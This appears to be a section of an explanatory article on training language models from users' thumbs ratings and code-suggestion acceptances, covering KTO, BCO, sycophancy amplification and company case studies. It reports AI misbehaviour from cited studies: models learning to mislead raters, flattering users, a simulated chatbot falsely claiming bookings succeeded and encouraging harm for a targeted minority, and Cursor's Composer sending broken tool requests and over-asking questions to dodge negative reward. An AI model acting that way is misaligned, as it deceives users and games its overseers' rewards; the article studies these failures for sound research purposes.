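Unlike paid annotators, ordinary users can skip a rating. Someone with no opinion about a greeting will probably not press either thumb. Voluntary ratings may therefore include fewer ratings given without an opinion, though they come from fewer people.

### Approval that rests on a mistake

Consistency checks can't detect a mistaken approval, because a rater who believes a false answer will approve it again. Developers have to compare the ratings with the facts to find such errors.

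In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see the instructions, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Judged against those checks, the crowdworkers underestimated the rates of factual errors and of misrepresentations of the user's request by 5 to 8 points when the answers were cautious and by 17 to 22 points when they were assertive. Other raters scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't show that a confident tone raises scores, since better answers may also sound more confident.

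*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) also found a difference between the advice people liked and the advice that helped them. It tested several styles of AI advice on people judging whether claims were true. The best-liked style produced no reliable gain in accuracy, while the style that helped most ranked in the middle for how much people liked it. People became more confident after advice in every style, even when their judgments hadn't improved.

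Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference fine-tuning that uses a reward model.) They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The story questions had two versions, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences:

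| Task | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was mistaken. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

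A later check of the code cast doubt on how far this applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. Training could therefore teach the model to be persuasive but could hardly teach it to be right.

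Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward model version with a newer language model and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the misleading behavior.

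In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic. They argue that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that human raters with little time can't check a long document either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens in practice.

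The original ratings still show that people under time pressure approved most of the wrong answers to the story questions after training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether their more accurate model would also have been better at getting people to approve its remaining errors.

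## How accept-or-reject ratings train a language model

Training changes a chatbot in response to its ratings, so a modest difference in approval rates can become a very large difference in behavior. A few approvals given by mistake or won by flattery can therefore matter in training, though they would hardly matter if the developer only wanted to know how popular the chatbot was.

### Why developers use single ratings

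A thumbs rating requires only one answer, which the user was going to read anyway, while a comparison requires two answers to the same prompt and someone willing to read both. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for comparison data as small.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method for accept-or-reject ratings, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The researchers thought that a model would learn less from a yes or a no than from a comparison, but that developers could make up for this with more data.

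KTO did better than expected. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from comparisons. In one test, human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to a reference answer in 72.9% of 214 cases, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model.

However, the researchers made most of their yes-or-no labels from comparisons, counting the preferred answer as approved and the other as rejected. A real user might have given both answers a thumbs down. The results therefore show that a model can learn well from yes-or-no labels, but not that users' own thumbs ratings make good labels.

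### Two training methods

Let *P*₀ be the probability that the original model gives a particular answer to a prompt, and *P* the probability that the model in training gives it. Both methods use the quantity

*r* = ln(*P* / *P*₀)

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. They also use the logistic function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)), where *e* is the constant 2.718. This function turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

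Training lowers a number called the loss, averaged over all the rated answers. In KTO, each rated answer adds

- *λ*₊ × (1 − σ(*β*(*r* − *z*))) if the user approved it
- *λ*₋ × (1 − σ(*β*(*z* − *r*))) if the user rejected it

The loss falls when approved answers rise above the reference point *z* and rejected ones drop below it. The weights *λ*₊ and *λ*₋ set how much approvals and rejections count, and *β* sets how quickly the loss levels off on either side of *z*. In theory, *z* is the average of *r* over the answers the model currently gives. Calculating this average is slow, so KTO estimates *z* by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, and uses zero if the estimate is negative.

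Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed a second method, BCO, which treats training as a prediction problem. It assumes that a user approves an answer with probability σ(*βr* − *δ*), and it penalizes the model for bad predictions:

Loss = −(average of ln σ(*βr* − *δ*) over approved answers) − (average of *w* ln σ(*δ* − *βr*) over rejected answers)

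The reference point *δ* is halfway between the average *βr* of approved answers and the average *βr* of rejected answers. If those averages are 0.8 and −0.2, *δ* is 0.3.

The weight *w* depends only on the prompt and estimates how much more often that prompt appears among the approvals than among the rejections. Suppose a chatbot writes well but codes badly, so most approvals concern writing and most rejections concern code. Without *w*, the model could lower its loss by learning to distinguish writing from code instead of good answers from bad ones. In a test with a small model, an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's 16.2% of the time when training used both *δ* and *w*, and 12.2% of the time when it used neither. The ratings were again artificial, because Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down.

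### One threshold for everybody

BCO assumes that users follow a version of the inequality *L* + *S* + *e* > *T* that leaves out the social payoff *S*. In its model, *βr* stands for the liking *L*, the reference point *δ* stands for the approval threshold *T*, and the logistic function describes the noise *e*. Without *S*, BCO treats an approval given out of politeness as a sign of liking.

KTO's *z* is also an assumed threshold, based on the idea that people judge an answer against everything else the chatbot might have written. Both methods calculate the threshold from the model's own probabilities and apply it to every rater, without measuring what real users require before they approve.

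The methods differ most when a rating is surprising. Suppose a user approves an answer that lies so far below the reference point that its predicted chance of approval is under 1%. BCO makes nearly its largest possible update, while KTO makes almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's small update as protection against mislabeled data, but warn that correct ratings that are hard to learn from may also have little effect.

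### How a small difference grows

With unlimited data, we can work out where a learner like BCO ends up. Suppose a share *a* of raters approve a certain answer. Leaving out *w* for now, the average loss on that answer is

−*a* ln σ(*βr* − *δ*) − (1 − *a*) ln σ(*δ* − *βr*)

Its slope with respect to *βr* is σ(*βr* − *δ*) − *a*. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted approval rate equals the true one, which happens when

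*βr* − *δ* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

The fraction *a* / (1 − *a*) is the odds of a yes. Replacing *r* with ln(*P* / *P*₀) and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *P*₀ × (*a* / (1 − *a*))^(1/*β*) × *e*^(*δ*/*β*)

The last factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The weight *w* multiplies the odds of all these answers by the same factor, so it cancels out too. Each answer's final probability is therefore proportional to its original probability times the odds of a yes raised to the power 1/*β*.

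Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model is equally likely to correct it or to flatter the user by agreeing. Users approve the correction 60% of the time and the flattering answer 80% of the time. The odds of approval are therefore 1.5 for the correction and 4 for the flattering answer, a ratio of 2.67. With *β* = 0.5, training squares this ratio, and the flattering answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the correction. With *β* = 0.1, the value Jung and colleagues used, training raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the flattering answer becomes about 18,000 times as likely.

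Much smaller differences in approval also grow. The table keeps the correction at 60% and shows how often the trained model would flatter the user:

| Approval of the flattering answer | Flattery with *β* = 0.5 | Flattery with *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 52% | 60% |
| 65% | 61% | 89% |
| 70% | 71% | 99% |
| 80% | 88% | 99.99% |

Training can make even a rare habit common. If the original model flattered users once in 1,000 answers, training with the approval rates in the last row would raise this to 95% of answers with *β* = 0.1, but to less than 1% with *β* = 0.5.

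The same arithmetic makes a model more honest if users approve corrections more often than flattery. It also makes some biases harmless. If pressure to be polite triples the odds of approval for every answer, approval rises from 60% to 82% for the correction and from 80% to 92% for the flattery. The ratio of the odds is still 2.67, so the trained model doesn't change. A bias affects this learner only if it multiplies the odds more for some answers than for others, as the pleasure of being agreed with does.

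### What changes in real training

The formula assumes unlimited ratings of every answer, a model that can give each answer any probability, and training that continues until the loss can fall no further. It also needs a reference point that can differ between prompts, whereas BCO uses one for all of them. Jung and colleagues went through their data only once, so their models may not have come close to this limit.

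Limited data adds another problem. If two equally good answers get 100 ratings each, chance could easily give one 73 approvals and the other 67. With *β* = 0.1, the idealized learner would make the first about 18 times as likely as the second. Real models partly avoid this because they learn from features that many answers share, such as length or tone. But for the same reason, ratings that reward flattery on one subject can make a model flatter people on others.

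Developers can also combine the ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did in its 2025 update to GPT-4o. The formula therefore shows which way the ratings push a model and how sensitive the result can be, but it doesn't predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

KTO doesn't follow the formula. For an answer with approval rate *a*, the average KTO loss falls as the answer becomes more likely if *aλ*₊ is greater than (1 − *a*)*λ*₋, which means that

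*a* > *λ*₋ / (*λ*₊ + *λ*₋)

With equal weights, KTO raises the probability of every answer that more than half of raters approve. Both answers in the example meet this condition, but raising the probability of one leaves less for the other. If both get the same number of ratings, the flattering answer ends up about 3 times as likely as the correction when *β* is small.

Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend choosing weights so that approvals in total count 1 to 1.5 times as much as rejections. If the two count equally in this example, the cutoff rises from 50% to 70%, the average approval rate of the two answers. KTO then makes the flattering answer more likely and the correction less likely for as long as training continues, so the choice of weights determines whether the correction survives.

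Training on comparisons has the same problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO, with unlimited data, also raises odds to the power 1/*β*, but it uses the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 73% of raters preferred the flattering answer, DPO would favor it as strongly as BCO does in the example.

### When training increases flattery

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed the more common method, which trains a reward model first. They proved that weak training of this kind makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can cause this increase. The effect nearly disappears when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there is little left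 to shift.

To measure how often agreeing with the user gets a higher reward, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

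They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the prompts where rewards favored it and reduced agreement on the others. A reward model that usually prefers the truth can therefore still make a chatbot more flattering on a large minority of questions.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example with approval rates of 60% and 80%, if the reward is the logarithm of the odds of approval, the penalty is ln 2.67, or 0.98. This returns the flattering answer to its original probability of 50%. They proved that no other correction that prevents the increase changes the trained model less, but they didn't test the penalty in training. The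 penalty requires software that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, and it doesn't remove any flattery the original model had.

They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake in it. This is untested, but nearly every thumbs rating in a chatbot comes from the user who asked the question.

### Rewards for code suggestions

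A programmer who accepts or ignores a suggested edit also gives a yes or a no. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company gets a huge number of ratings without asking programmers for any.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these responses. In a simplified version, the model earns +0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

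0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows a suggestion only then. With these values, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. KTO's weights create a cutoff in the same way, since a reward of *λ*₊ for each yes and a penalty of *λ*₋ for each no break even when the chance of a yes is *λ*₋ / (*λ*₊ + *λ*₋).

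Cursor trains Tab by letting it vary its suggestions, then making the ones that earned more reward more likely. This method works only with users' responses to suggestions from the current version, so the company releases new versions throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. Cursor later used a similar approach for its coding agent, Composer.

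The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Suppose programmers used to accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions. They would now accept about 303 of 790 and reject 487 instead of 700, so the gain would be fewer interruptions.

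### What accepting a suggestion measures

An accept rate can rise even if no suggestion gets better. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, a similar assistant. They estimated that a filter could hide 52.9% of the suggestions, of which programmers would have rejected 91.3%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would hide about 48 that programmers would have rejected and 5 that they would have accepted. The accept rate would rise from 22.5% to about 38%, but programmers would accept a fifth fewer suggestions. (The paper gives 45.6%, because its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

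Training for acceptance can also favor short suggestions, since a programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than ten lines that may contain an error. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cutting each solution off at every possible point. When the program already contained at least one line, the highest-scoring version stopped within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it contained only the first word or symbol.

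Cursor's simplified reward would favor short suggestions that are likely to be accepted, because it ignores length. On average, a one-line suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35, while a ten-line suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15, even though the second would add more accepted code. The company's actual reward is more complicated and takes size into account.

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion doesn't always show whether it was useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a suggestion can remind a programmer of the right function even if its details are wrong. The programmer then rejects it and types the correct version. Programmers also reject good suggestions when they don't want one at that moment.

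In an earlier study by Mozannar's team, 21 programmers recalled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. Adding this information raised a model's accuracy in predicting their responses from 61.9% to 83.6%. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on the programmer's situation, which the editor can't observe directly. An acceptance usually shows, at most, that the programmer preferred the suggestion to nothing at that moment.

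People also differ in how readily they accept. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analyzed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. The two most important predictors of a programmer's next response were the share of earlier suggestions they had accepted and the version of the editing software, a rough proxy for the AI model's version. A programmer with a high accept rate may have a low threshold, or may do routine work for which the suggestions are better. In the Microsoft data, earlier data on the same programmer improved predictions only slightly, though the predictor already used the programmer's most recent responses.

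### Lenient and strict raters

A difference in thresholds does the most damage when lenient and strict people rate different kinds of answers. Suppose a chatbot gives shorter answers on phones than on computers, and that its phone users happen to be more lenient. Lenient raters approve 90% of detailed answers and 80% of brief ones. Strict raters approve 50% and 30%. Both groups approve detailed answers more often, but the totals give the opposite impression:

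| | Approvals of detailed answers | Approvals of brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Strict raters | 40 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

With *β* = 0.1, the idealized learner would make a brief answer about 190 times as likely as an equally common detailed one. BCO's weight *w* doesn't help, because it corrects for differences between prompts, and here both groups may have asked the same questions.

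A separate reference point for each group would solve the problem. Among lenient raters, the odds of a yes are 9 for detailed answers and 4 for brief ones. Among strict raters, they are 1 and 0.43. In both groups, the odds are about 2.3 times as high for detailed answers, so the learner would favor those. It wouldn't have to determine whether the first group is easier to please or enjoys the chatbot more, because it would only compare answers that the same group rated. This method fails if each group rates only one kind of answer.

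Developers could go further and estimate a threshold for each person, but most people give few ratings. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) addresses this problem for scores from 0 to 100. Its method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's ratings and estimates two numbers for each person: how high their scores usually are, and how much their score rises when the model's reward rises. It then moves both numbers toward the average for all raters, and does so more when the person's ratings are few or erratic. For example, if someone seems to score 20 points above average, but chance errors in such estimates are as large as the true differences between people, the method lowers the estimate to 10 points above average.

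Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. The typical error in predicting a person's rating was 25.5 points with one formula for everyone, 23.7 with a separate formula for each person, and 23.3 with the adjusted formulas. Most of the improvement came from learning how high each person's ratings usually are, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards at random.

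The correction left the model's accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person preferred at 68.3%, because it stretches or shifts one person's predicted scores without changing their order. It also can't undo a mistake like the preference for brief answers, because it comes after the reward model's training on the pooled ratings. To prevent that, a developer would have to include the personal thresholds while training the reward model.

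### Learning one person's taste

Another way to avoid pooling is to adjust the model separately for each user. In May 2026, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* proposed a method for this called C-BPO. It counts texts from the user's own history, such as past reviews or headlines, as approved and texts by other users as rejected, so no one has to rate anything.

Other people's texts also have qualities that the user likes, such as clear grammar and staying on the subject. If the model treats all of them as rejected, it learns to avoid these qualities too. C-BPO assumes that a share *α* of the other users' texts are of a kind the user would approve, and removes their expected effect. Let *N*(others) be the average loss from treating the other users' texts as rejected, and *N*(own) the average loss from treating the user's own texts that way. The corrected loss for rejected texts is

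(*N*(others) − *α* × *N*(own)) / (1 − *α*)

If the result is negative, the method uses zero. Suppose *N*(others) is 1.0, *N*(own) is 1.6 and *α* is 0.4. The approved kind of text accounts for 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 of the 1.0. The remaining 0.36 comes from the other 60% of the texts, so the corrected loss is 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6. C-BPO adds the usual loss for approved texts. Its reference point is the midpoint of two running averages, one for the user's texts and one for everyone else's, so that having far more texts from other people doesn't shift it.

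The researchers tested the method on five writing tasks, using a score from 0 to 1 for how many words the model's text shared with what the user had really written:

| Task | Training on the user's own texts only | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
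| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than a method that ignored the other users, while C-BPO did better on every task. The best value of *α* was higher when the other users resembled the person in question, as the theory predicts. The gains were modest, and C-BPO needs access to other people's texts, which may be private.

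C-BPO corrects for tastes that people share, which is a different problem from some people approving more readily than others. Its tests measured how closely the model imitated a person's writing, but people don't always want a chatbot to write as they do. Someone who asks for help with a review may approve a draft because it is better than what they would have written.

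## What ratings from users of AI systems have shown

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have trained AI models on the reactions of their own users and published accounts of the results. Meta and Cursor report gains, but all three companies found that training on these reactions could also reward behavior they didn't want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

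OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

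Suppose a correction scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer on the main signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

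OpenAI's A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update also used as a reward in training. If people approve of flattery, a more flattering model scores higher in training and in the test. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a version trained on everything except those ratings.

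Models can also learn to flatter before anyone rates them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often each model flattered users in three tests, before and after preference fine-tuning:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
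| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

Preference fine-tuning increased flattery in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the flattery was already there after an earlier training stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers.

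Human preferences may still have contributed to the flattery. Other AI models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had already gone through preference fine-tuning, so they may have passed on flattery learned from human ratings. The three models also learned from comparisons between answers, not from their own users' thumbs ratings. Still, the results suggest that ratings often amplify a tendency the model already has.

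### Thumbs ratings in Meta's character chats

*CharacterFlywheel*, a report from Meta, covers 15 versions of the models behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of the eight increased how much people used the characters.

The main reward came from paid annotators who compared answers. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the chat within ten minutes or react to the latest message with a thumbs-up emoji. In a small study, the predicted thumbs-ups largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Meta found four biases that made the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for training:

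- Users often skip a clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the final answer, so the prediction favors long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. The prediction therefore favors flattering pleasantries.
- The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict ratings by recognizing the use, without judging the answer.
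- The prediction relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the chat.

A prediction can be accurate for ordinary chats and still be a bad training target. Characters normally say good night when a chat is ending, so a model that scores "good night" highly will often be right. But once training rewards high scores, the character can raise its score by adding pleasantries to any answer.

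The last two biases cause a different problem. If the score depends only on the kind of chat, every possible answer to a message gets the same score, so training can't favor one answer over another. A character might still raise its score by steering the conversation toward a use that gets more thumbs up.

Meta still uses the predictions, but only to help rank answers. A model writes several answers to the same message, and Meta trains on the highest-ranked one if it scores high enough. The predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the chat continues are extra scores in this ranking. Because they only help choose among answers already written, there is less room to exploit their errors.

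A reward model for user conversations scored version 12 of Meta's model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one for internal test chats did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, people who used the characters at all used them 2.9% less than before. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned to score well with the reward model instead of pleasing users.

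Some unwanted behavior had causes other than ratings. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't raise the scores. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Harm aimed at a few users

A chatbot can also learn to flatter or mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played people who asked a chatbot for help and then gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds, using KTO, the method for accept-or-reject ratings.

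In one scenario, users wanted to book a trip through a chatbot, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done and tended to reject answers that admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, some users wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

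Even such a small group can affect which behavior earns the most approval. Suppose that 2% of users approve harmful encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves good advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns 79.2% approval. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can raise this to 80.2% by giving harmful encouragement only to the 2%. A developer who looked only at overall approval would see a rise of one percentage point.

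Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often missed the harmful behavior, and the remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the behavior. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. After this filtering, the chatbot in the booking scenario stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but began discouraging users from booking.

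The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Rated conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might weaken a user's judgment or control, were more likely to have a thumbs up than rated conversations in general. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and we can't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

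### How Cursor's coding agent avoided bad ratings

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on what programmers do instead of on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, much as it trains Tab. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and programmers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

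During training, Composer also found two ways to avoid negative rewards. One involved the requests it sends to tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrectly formatted requests, so Composer learned to send broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a successful task earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1 point and a discarded one earns 0. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so a broken request, which gets the task discarded, scores better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

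Composer also learned to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. The predicted thumbs-ups at Meta had the opposite effect and discouraged clarifying questions. The way a developer scores answers that get no reaction can therefore lead a model to ask more of these questions or fewer.

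Composer could also improve both figures from the A/B tests by avoiding difficult edits, since programmers are more likely to keep easy edits and would have fewer failures to complain about. To know whether Composer has become more useful, Cursor also has to track how much work Composer completes.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users, who are trying to get something done, make cheating harder than a simulated test does. The argument is good when applied to code, since a programmer will usually notice when a program doesn't run. It is weaker for flattery, which users may not notice or may enjoy.

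### Who presses the button

Ratings can make a chatbot look worse than it is when dissatisfied users rate more often. If users are satisfied with 80% of its answers but are three times as likely to rate an answer when dissatisfied, only 57% of the ratings will be positive.

In general, if a share *s* of readers are satisfied and dissatisfied readers are *k* times as likely to rate, the share of positive ratings is

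*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

The same chatbot can therefore look excellent or poor, depending on *k*:

| How often dissatisfied readers rate, compared with satisfied ones | Positive ratings when 80% are satisfied |
|---|---|
| A third as often | 92% |
| Equally often | 80% |
| Three times as often | 57% |
| Five times as often | 44% |

More ratings don't solve the problem, because they come from the same kinds of people. A developer could estimate *k* by asking a random sample of users for a rating and persuading nearly all of them to answer.

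*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to rate, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. In a dataset of 88,920 chatbot conversations, software found signs of dissatisfaction in users' messages in 12% of conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5%. Only 30% of the conversations with either sign were positive, but most users could still have been satisfied. The figure would be the same if 80% were satisfied and dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to show how they felt.

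If *k* stays the same, the version that satisfies more people still gets a higher share of positive ratings, so a developer can use the ratings to compare two versions. But a new version may also change who rates. For example, it might satisfy 75% of readers instead of 80%, but have a friendlier tone that makes satisfied readers twice as likely to press thumbs up. *k* would then fall from 3 to 1.5, and positive ratings would rise from 57% to 67% even though fewer readers were satisfied.

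Selection can distort training in the same way. The odds of a thumbs up among readers who rate are the true odds of satisfaction divided by *k*. The idealized learner responds only to ratios between the odds, so *k* cancels out if it is the same for every answer. But if satisfied readers are twice as likely to rate one of two equally good answers as the other, that answer's odds of a thumbs up double. With *β* = 0.1, the learner would make it about 1,000 times as likely as the other.

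### Are users' complaints too noisy to learn from?

Researchers disagree about whether the feedback that users write during a conversation is good enough to train on. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found it noisy in two collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, from a free chatbot. Complaints and corrections were common in both, while praise was rare.

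Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more offensive than average in both collections, and users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request. Some LMSYS users praised the chatbot to encourage it to break its rules.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. A stronger model wrote new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with or without being shown the complaint. The researchers trained two smaller models on the answers from each collection, which gave four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 short sets of questions, giving the stronger model the complaints raised the smaller models' scores in three comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered their scores in all four.

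Some of the noise came from the software the researchers used to find the feedback. In the harder of two checks, it correctly sorted only 55% of messages into praise, complaint or neither. A thumbs rating doesn't have this problem, because the user chooses the category.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback does help but that automated evaluations often miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests and asked two models to revise them. The table shows how often each model fixed the error:

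| What the model learned from the feedback | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs down. This minimal feedback added 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one, but an explanation added much more.

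Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a strong language model as a judge to compare the revisions made with and without feedback. When only the larger model's revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. It tended to favor improvements in style, and it often had trouble finding the errors that the larger model couldn't find by itself.

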